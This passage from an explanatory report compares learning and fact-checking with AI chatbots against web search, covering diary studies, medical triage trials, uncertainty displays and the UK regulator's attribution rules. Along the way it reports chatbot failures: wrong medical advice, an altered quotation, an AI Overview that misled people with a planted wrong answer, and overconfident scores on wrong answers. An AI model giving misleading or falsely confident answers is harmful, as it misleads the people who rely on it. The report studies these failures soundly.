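A more serious problem is that more than half of the participants left or were removed for poor diary entries, so the remaining groups may have differed despite random assignment. Of those who finished, 76% of the Google group had been to university, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group. That difference could account for some of the gap in scores.

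### What the diaries show about control

Mittal and colleagues analysed 98 diary entries from the ChatGPT group and 140 from the Google group, and sorted them by what people had done, such as browsing, choosing between sources or checking a fact.

ChatGPT users opened with a narrow question in 33% of their entries, compared with 4% for Google users. One participant gave ChatGPT their height, weight and activity level and asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate they should eat. A Google user looked up the amounts recommended for a balanced meal and found a dietitian's blog that gave the ranges for an average diet. Both got a usable answer, but the Google user learned a rule that applies to other people too. ChatGPT also reused details from earlier days, so even a broad question could produce a personal plan.

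Google users described casual browsing in 44% of their entries, compared with 9% for ChatGPT users. No ChatGPT user described choosing information by the credibility of its source, while Google users did so 43 times.

In their diaries, ChatGPT users recorded checking the accuracy of what they had read only seven times. Four times they relied on what they already knew, and three times they consulted another source, with one person responsible for two of those three. Three other entries mention an intention to check but no actual check. Google users recorded 31 checks, 27 of them against another source. That is 22 checks per 100 entries with Google and seven with ChatGPT.

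These counts are rough because people do not write down everything they do, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating them as measurements. Someone who uses a search engine and opens three pages about protein to learn more has also compared three sources, so checking takes almost no extra work. A ChatGPT user has to check the answer as a separate task.

The two groups also took away different things. Almost all the Google entries (97%) mention a principle or basic fact, compared with 66% of the ChatGPT entries. Nearly half of the ChatGPT entries mention a finished product such as a meal plan or a grocery list, compared with 6% of the Google entries. One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each nutrient a balanced meal needs and received a meal plan, followed by an offer of a grocery list. This person had always found meal planning overwhelming and intended to keep using ChatGPT for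 it. That is sensible for someone who just wants a meal plan, but the test rewarded people who could plan without help.

Some ChatGPT users felt they had lost control over their learning. They disliked being unable to pick their own sources and said the suggested follow-up questions kept pulling them off the subject. One argued with the chatbot about whether people should see a doctor before changing their diet, then gave up. Mittal and colleagues conclude that steering the process took more mental effort for ChatGPT users, though they inferred this from the diaries and did not measure it. Still, people ended up satisfied in 88% of ChatGPT entries and 89% of Google entries.

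### Advice written from links and from summaries

Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarises seven much larger experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, with 10,462 people in total. Melumad and Yun theorise that people learn a subject partly by finding sources and working out how they fit together, so a summary that does this for them leaves them with shallower knowledge, even if it contains the same facts.

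Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. The second was a stricter test of the theory. Its 1,979 participants could type one query, but whatever they typed, the researchers showed them the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third compared Google's links with Google's AI Overview, to rule out the possibility that people were simply reacting to a different brand.

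People who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. That advice was shorter and more similar from person to person, and readers were less likely to adopt it.

Adding sources did not remove the difference. In an experiment with about 800 people that used a version of ChatGPT with web links, only about one in four clicked on any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who was not involved, told the magazine that following the links or checking the facts would bring some of the benefits of a web search, but that people don't naturally use chatbots this way.

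Melumad and Yun measured "depth" using people's own reports, judges' ratings and software that analysed the advice. These measures show that people who read summaries wrote thinner advice, but they are less direct than a test of what people knew, because someone who has read a short summary may write a short text and still know the main facts. The summary readers also spent less time on the subject, so the experiments can't show how they would have done if they had spent the saved time reading more. Mittal and colleagues reduced this problem by setting a minimum time for both groups.

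Hedrih adds that the participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and that the first experiments had them advise a hypothetical friend. Later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to the participants, which weakens the objection about the hypothetical friend but not the one about pay.

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), an earlier comparison with a similar result, found that students who used a language model instead of a search engine to research a scientific question spent less mental effort but inquired less deeply. The lower effort seems to conflict with the greater burden that Mittal and colleagues describe, but both findings could be right, because reading one tidy answer is easy, while getting a chatbot to answer the way one wants can be tiring.

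### Studies in which chatbot users learned more

Research on formal education is more favourable to chatbots. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, combined 12 studies with 955 students in which some used a language model as a personal learning aid. It compares results from different tests with the standardised mean difference:

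SMD = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation of the scores

The students with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on theoretical knowledge. The same formula gives −0.55 for the final test in the nutrition study, almost the same size in the opposite direction.

Neither figure is precise. The review rates the certainty of its evidence as very low, and its trials' results vary so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from −0.81 to +1.88. The nutrition result falls inside that range.

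Other reviews have similar findings. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies. All four tended to find moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge among students who used language models, though one found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. Individual studies still have mixed results. In one study described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

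These results do not show whether a chatbot teaches better than a search engine, because they mostly compare chatbots with other ways of studying. A student on a course may use a chatbot to practise, and also has a syllabus, a teacher and an exam. Someone learning about nutrition at home has none of these, and can stop once they have a meal plan. The chatbot's design probably matters too, since some educational chatbots ask questions and give feedback, while an ordinary chatbot tends to give the finished answer.

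Students' results also depend on whether they keep the chatbot during the test. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI and then lost access to it did worse than people who had never used it.

### Judging symptoms with a chatbot or the usual methods

A person with a sudden headache needs to decide whether to call an ambulance, not to learn neurology. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested such decisions with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The Oxford-led team had three doctors write ten scenarios and agree on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

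Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a response and naming the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People who relied on their usual methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. All four groups chose the right response only around 43% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

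Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find where the loss occurred. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, well below what the models managed alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

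More was lost when people went from the chatbot's suggestions to their own answers. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, no more than about half of the people who saw a relevant condition went on to name one, whereas everyone who received a correct figure in the vehicle experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues chose the right car. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. People's final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they were hardly better than a random pick from the suggestions. Many people passed over a correct answer that was on their screen, which is the reverse of over-reliance.

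Most people in the fourth group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). This may explain why they did better at naming conditions. They didn't have to describe the scenario in a message, where they might leave out symptoms, and they could compare the whole description with a page written for patients. They could also draw on what they already knew. The trial didn't test which of these helped. It may also have mixed the two methods slightly, because some people in the fourth group may have read an AI Overview while searching. Aral and colleagues found AI Overviews on about half of health searches in late 2024 in the seven countries that then had them, including the UK.

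The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. But better medical knowledge would not have helped much in this trial, because the models already had most of the answers. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might help much more. When GPT-4o played the patient in place of the participants, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which suggests that better conversations can improve the results from the same models.

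The participants were also imagining symptoms, mostly of common illnesses. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to weigh several possibilities.

### Whether people see a narrower range of views

A person who asks a chatbot "Would traction help my sciatica?" may never hear about exercise or simply waiting. Experiments by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) support this concern. According to Mittal and colleagues' summary of them, people ask more personal, opinionated and specific questions in conversation than they would type into a search engine, which could strengthen "information bubbles". The narrow opening questions in the nutrition diaries fit this pattern. Aral and colleagues describe experiments in which people who used a chatbot instead of a results page also read a narrower set of views, and an opinionated chatbot tended to reinforce what they already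 thought.

The Washington Post's 38-day randomised test of AI answers in its site search seems to contradict this. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* sorts the newspaper's articles into 58 topics and measures the spread of each person's reading with the effective number of topics:

N = e^(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of a person's reading that falls on each topic. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics gets a score of 4. If 70% goes to one topic and 10% to each of the other three, the score falls to about 2.6.

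| | Ordinary search | AI answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Effective topics per reader, counting articles and AI answers | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective topics per reader, counting opened articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Readers reached by the most widely read topics, articles and answers | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers reached by the most widely read topics, opened articles only | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| Words per reader in opened articles and displayed answers | 1,710 | 1,953 |

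With AI answers, people covered more topics and had more topics in common with other readers, but nearly all of this depends on counting an answer as read as soon as it appeared on the screen. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers covered no more topics than before. Their reading did shift slightly towards less popular topics, with the share taken up by the ten most popular falling from 40.7% to 38.1%.

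The paper also counts an AI answer as equal to a whole article. Total "information consumption" rises by 82% on this measure, but the number of words rises by only 14%, because a typical answer had about 120 words and a typical article more than 1,000. The main results hold when the researchers count each answer as half an article, but by length an answer is closer to a tenth. An answer that cites five articles is also likely to cover more topics than a single article, even if it says little about each.

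The bigger difference from the earlier experiments is that the Post test counted topics, such as immigration or the Supreme Court, while the chatbot experiments looked at the range of views on a single question. Both findings could be true, because a person can read about more topics while seeing only one view of each. The Post's answers also drew on one newspaper's archive, and the ordinary results still appeared below them. The test ran through the last weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, but the pattern held when the researchers excluded political topics.

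The Post's readers kept looking after they saw an answer. They searched 29% more often than the other group, and 14% of their searches led straight to an article that the answer cited. This is some evidence that an AI answer can lead to further reading when its sources are a few familiar articles on the same site. To find out whether it also exposes people to a broader range of views, the researchers would have to compare the answers with their source articles and see which arguments the answers left out.

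## When checking is worth the effort, and what makes it cheaper

People don't check most AI answers, which is often sensible because checking takes time, most answers are right, and many wrong ones do little harm. Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how reliably a check would catch it.

### The arithmetic of a single check

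A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the share of errors that the check catches, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. (In the formula for the vehicle experiment, p stood for the share of correct replies, so it means the reverse here.) The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. L and c need the same unit, and minutes will do for both. A wrong answer that sends someone across town to a closed shop might cost 60 minutes.

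The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a ranked search takes six minutes and leaves the reader with a wrong answer 5% of the time. A chatbot takes two minutes and is wrong 10% of the time. Checking the chatbot's answer adds three minutes and catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of answers are still wrong afterwards. The full cost of each method is its time plus its average loss:

| Method | Expected cost in minutes | If L is 10 | If L is 60 | If L is 500 |
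|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked search | 6 + 0.05L | 6.5 | 9 | 31 |
| Chatbot, unchecked | 2 + 0.10L | 3 | 8 | 52 |
| Chatbot, checked | 5 + 0.02L | 5.2 | 6.2 | 15 |

Checking is worthwhile once L exceeds 37.5 minutes, because 0.10 × 0.80 × 37.5 = 3 minutes. If the only choice were between an unchecked chatbot answer and a ranked search, search would be better once L passed 80 minutes.

Readers have to guess p, and a bad guess can waste a lot of time. Someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, won't check until L reaches 187.5 minutes. If L is 180, this person spends an average of 20 minutes if they leave the answer unchecked and 8.6 if they check it. Someone who guesses 40% checks too often, including when L is only ten minutes.

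It's also easy to overestimate d. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who checked on Google were likely to find the same mistake that the chatbot had made. If a three-minute check catches only 20% of errors, it's worth making only when L is at least 150 minutes.

### A film's running time and a drug interaction

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long a film is so that they can catch a bus afterwards, and a wrong answer would mean a 15-minute wait. With the illustrative figures, a check takes three minutes and saves an average of 1.2, so it wastes time. Checking is even less worthwhile if the film is well known, because the chatbot is less likely to be wrong.

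A person on blood thinners might ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. If a wrong answer led to three days in hospital, L would be 4,320 minutes, counting only the lost time. A three-minute check would then be worth the time even if the chatbot were wrong only once in 1,000 answers. People will therefore need to check answers to questions like this one for a long time, even as models improve.

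A high L also justifies a slower, more reliable check. At a 10% error rate, the three-minute check still leaves an average loss of 86 minutes because it misses one error in five. A ten-minute call to a pharmacist who catches 99% of errors reduces that to about four minutes.

The question about traction lies between the two. Six clinic appointments, at an hour each including travel, would take 360 minutes and some money. The check prevents an average loss of about 29 minutes, nearly ten times as long as the check takes.

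### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one reader and one answer. If a million people read the same wrong running time and each waits 15 minutes for a bus, together they lose about 28 years. Each was right not to check, because nobody's own wait justified three minutes of work. But one check by the company that produced the answer could have saved all of them the wait, which is a good reason to expect more care from the company than from its users.

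Sometimes the person who could check an answer is not the one harmed if it is wrong. Someone who looks up a drug for an elderly parent, or posts an answer in a neighbourhood group, may consider only their own inconvenience when deciding whether to check. Wrong answers can also end up on web pages, where other chatbots may find and cite them.

Checking is also practice. In the nutrition diaries Mittal and colleagues collected, people using Google recorded about three times as many checks as people using ChatGPT. Someone who rarely checks will probably get slower at it and miss more errors, which raises c and lowers d for later questions. They also learn less about how often the chatbot is wrong. An occasional check on an unimportant question is worth more than the formula suggests, since it improves the reader's estimate of p.

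Finally, a check can persuade someone to reject a correct answer. Suppose this happens to 5% of correct answers and does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. With the illustrative figures, checking is then worthwhile only when L is above about 86 minutes, more than twice the earlier threshold. Some participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues did reject correct answers.

### Over-reliance as a choice

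Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose how much to rely on an AI by weighing effort against reward. Researchers have often attributed over-reliance instead to habits of mind, such as sticking with the first answer one sees. The paper tested its explanation in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four exits, and the AI picked the wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze, where a wrong choice appeared as a line through a wall.

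On small mazes, the drawn route made no difference, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong choices. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because they took a lot of effort to follow. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong choices. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

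These results fit the formula well. The drawn route lowered c and the bonus raised L, and people relied less on the AI in both cases. But the participants had some idea of p, because they practised with the AI beforehand and the researchers told them after each practice maze whether their answer was right. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback.

A line through a wall also settles whether the answer is right, which few explanations do. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only when it helps people verify the answer. They reviewed 29 comparisons from published studies to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. Five of the 29 explanations let people verify the answer, and all five produced this gain. Of the other 24, 21 produced no gain, and in the remaining three, people did as well with only the AI's answer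 and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it is.

Highlighted text is enough to check some AI answers but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted page can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. But if an AI judges whether a film review is positive, highlighting the words that most influenced it isn't enough, because the review may contain those words and the verdict may still be wrong. In one example, the AI highlights praise for the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible.

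Checking an answer that depends on a comparison takes more evidence. Fok and Weld imagine asking an AI for the nearest of three exits in a maze. A drawn route to the AI's choice proves only that the exit is reachable. To check that it is the nearest, people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, a link that confirms the cargo space of a recommended SUV doesn't show that the SUV is better than the vehicle it was compared with.

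Fok and Weld also question the usual practice of judging reliance by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. They would judge it by what the person could expect beforehand. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should normally accept the AI's answer, even though it will occasionally be wrong. On that view, accepting an answer about blood thinners without checking is careless even if the answer is correct, whereas someone who accepts a wrong running time without checking has just been unlucky.

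Participants in experiments who earn the same fee whatever they answer have little reason to check. The effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that some experiments overstate how often people would skip checks when they have more at stake.

### Showing the passage

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand how reliable the system is. In the formula, a quotation from the source should lower c, and a good confidence score should correct the reader's estimate of p.

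In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency tested quotations as a way to check AI answers. They asked people to judge AI-generated details from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong. One group checked the details against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that had the most relevant words in common with the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

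People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. People with the explanations were also faster, but they accepted more wrong answers. This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong.

Both aids lowered c, but the explanations also lowered d. A quicker check can be less worthwhile if it misses more errors. If reading an explanation cut the check from three minutes to one but caught only 25% of errors, it would not be worth doing until L reached 40 minutes, compared with 37.5 minutes for the full check.

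The paragraphs worked less well for complicated answers, such as a list of several threats to an animal. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may do better with the whole article for these. The experiment also gave everyone the right source, whereas a quotation from a clinic's website can confirm only that the clinic made the claim, not whether the claim is true.

In October 2026, Google changed its links to put more of them inside the text of an answer, so readers don't have to guess which source belongs to which sentence. But they still have to open the page and find the passage. A link can already make most browsers scroll to a particular phrase and highlight it, which would remove much of that work. A preview on the results page would remove more, and the students Ouyang and Narechania tested seemed to prefer previews to opening the source.

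The quotation has to come straight from the page, because a language model that writes out a quotation can change it, as Gemini did with the satirical radio sketch. Ordinary software can copy the text exactly, as search engines do for the extracts under their links.

### Marking uncertainty

An accurate signal of doubt would tell readers which answers to check. In the vehicle experiment, colouring doubtful numbers helped people choose correctly, but a more recent test went badly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before they answered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

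| Display | Effect compared with the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | (baseline) |
| One uncertainty bar for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A diagram with a score for each step of the argument | Less confidence in their own answers, and less outside checking |
| Red shading on individual words | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. The diagram gave the most detail about the AI's reasoning, with arguments for and against the answer, and people who saw it made fewer outside checks. They may have felt that studying the diagram counted as checking. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so they were not independent evidence.

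The scores were part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used scores much like those current methods produce, and note that models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Word-by-word scores can also reflect uncertainty about which word to use, even when the model has high confidence in the fact. Readers who see shading on a few unimportant words may conclude that the rest of the answer is safe to trust.

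The vehicle experiment probably went better because people could ask again for a marked number. Readers of a medical answer can't tell from a shaded word what to do next. The wording of the doubt also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

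### Getting a second answer

Asking another chatbot takes less time than reading a web page, and a disagreement shows the reader that at least one answer is wrong. How much an agreement is worth depends on whether the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the first is wrong 10% of the time, and the second always agrees with its correct answers but disagrees with only 40% of the wrong ones. If the two agree, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 10% to about 6%:

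0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 0.0625

If the second chatbot disagreed with 95% of the wrong answers, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Two chatbots that draw on the same popular but mistaken web pages are closer to the 40% case, and the reader can't tell which case applies.

Indirect evidence suggests that getting a second answer helps. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted other AI tools did better, but they had chosen to, so the tools may not be the reason. Asking the same system again can also show that an answer is uncertain, since AI Overviews sometimes change their answer within minutes. Wording the second question neutrally helps, as it did with the dates of the Copenhagen conference.

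A second answer is most useful for deciding whether a longer check is worthwhile. If the two answers disagree, the chance of an error is high enough to justify opening the sources even when little is at stake. If they agree, it still makes sense to check anything as serious as a drug interaction.

### A chatbot that asks questions back

A chatbot could also coach readers to judge sources themselves. Bink and colleagues tested this in their experiment on health questions with 261 people, all of whom could search the web. One group saw only links, and another also saw the AI Overview with its planted wrong answer. The third group saw the same overview and a "copilot", a chatbot that would not answer the question but asked people how they would judge a source and suggested methods such as looking up who runs a website.

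| | Links only | Links and overview | Links, overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Confidence in their answer, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The misleading overview clearly did harm. The copilot group scored between the overview group and the group with links only. The researchers describe its score as matching the links-only group's, which is generous because it was almost 14 points lower. That difference missed the strict significance threshold they had set because they were testing four hypotheses, but it would have met the usual one. The copilot group's nine-point lead over the overview group could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the copilot undid the harm.

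Nearly everyone in the copilot group used the copilot, for about three minutes on average in a study designed to take seven. Many then opened no web pages, although across the whole experiment 62% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who did not. In the formula, the copilot raised c but not d. One participant told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others liked being made to think. A single question may also be too little time for people to benefit from a new skill.

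About 40% of the extracts in the search results supported the treatment and 19% opposed it, although only one of the three treatments works. Of people's first clicks, 56% went to extracts that only supported the treatment and 2% to extracts that only opposed it. Only 33% of all participants gave the right answer about traction. Advice to check does little good if people then open a page that agrees with what they hope to hear.

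### The British rules on attribution

In Britain, the quality of Google's links is now partly a legal matter. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in October 2025 that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, sets out Google's duties to anyone who publishes on the web. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026.

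Google must take reasonable steps to attribute web content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach it. The CMA says this is partly to let users check whether the content is true. When choosing how to attribute content, Google may also consider the user's experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources. Many publishers wanted the rule to require "prominent" attribution or set a minimum standard. The CMA refused to prescribe a design, saying that people can reasonably disagree about the best one and that a fixed design could hinder improvements.

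The regulator also dropped a draft reference to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had argued that this wording could force it to list dozens of irrelevant pages. The regulator accepted that it is technically hard to identify which pages contributed most. That would also make it hard for a reader to know which link to open first.

An earlier draft would have required Google to publish measurements of its AI answers' factual accuracy, which would have helped readers estimate p. The CMA dropped this requirement because only Google would have had to publish, so nobody could have compared it with its rivals, and because the CMA had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than its rivals' answers. Google must still explain how it tries to ensure and measure accuracy and, according to the regulator's short summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*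 (2026), how publishers can report missing or inaccurate attribution. The public still depends on outside audits, like the one by Xu and colleagues, for error rates.

The regulator may judge the attribution rule by counting links in AI answers or by gathering evidence on users' trust. Both are poor measures of whether people can check an answer, because an answer can include many dead links, and links can raise trust even when they don't work. A better test would be to time how long people take to confirm or refute claims in a sample of answers using the links.

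### Opting out, and what readers lose

The CMA's rules also let publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI features without losing their place in the ordinary results. Publishers can withhold pages from model training, including later adjustments to a model, and from "grounding", the use of web pages to write or check an answer. On the day of the decision, Google began testing an opt-out switch for website owners that covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the overviews in Discover, its feed of suggested articles, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026). Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*.

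Letting publishers opt out can make answers worse, because the ones that leave may be the best sources. Gemini's answers already lack the BBC and Reuters, which have opted out. If the publisher of Cochrane's reviews opted out and a clinic that sells traction did not, an overview about back pain would rely on weaker evidence. Readers who clicked through to check it would find only the weaker pages.

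The CMA accepted that withdrawals from training could affect quality but did not expect a significant effect, because Google has a very large index and can pay publishers for content. Payment could work, but the size of the index is a weak argument for specialised questions. Thousands of pages discuss traction, for example, but many repeat the findings of a few reviews, so losing one review could matter more than losing hundreds of other pages.

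Some publishers told the regulator that they could not risk opting out because AI Overviews are so prominent and users rely on them so much. Google's single switch also covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode. In Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, Chris Dicker, the head of Candr Media Group, worried that Google might eventually add all of Discover, which many publishers depend on for visitors. The regulator decided against separate controls for each feature because they would add complexity and it had seen no evidence that publishers needed them.

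If the publishers are right, few will leave and readers will lose few sources, but publishers will gain little bargaining power. The regulator expects the option to strengthen their position and help them keep producing good pages, which would benefit readers in the long run. It has promised further measures if publishers don't get a fair return. Google must report every six months in the first year on how many publishers use the controls. These reports should show whether the fear of lost sources or the fear of lost visitors was better founded.

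Google has until early March 2027 to let publishers withdraw single pages. The CMA sees this as a remedy for publishers whose work Google misreports. This is partly why it rejected a formal complaints process, which it also thought would be too burdensome for an index of billions of websites. Google said during the consultation that withdrawing pages one at a time might not fix a systematic problem. Withdrawal might not help readers either. If a newspaper withdraws an article that an overview has misquoted, the overview can repeat the error from another site's copy and will no longer link to the original, where readers could have spotted it.
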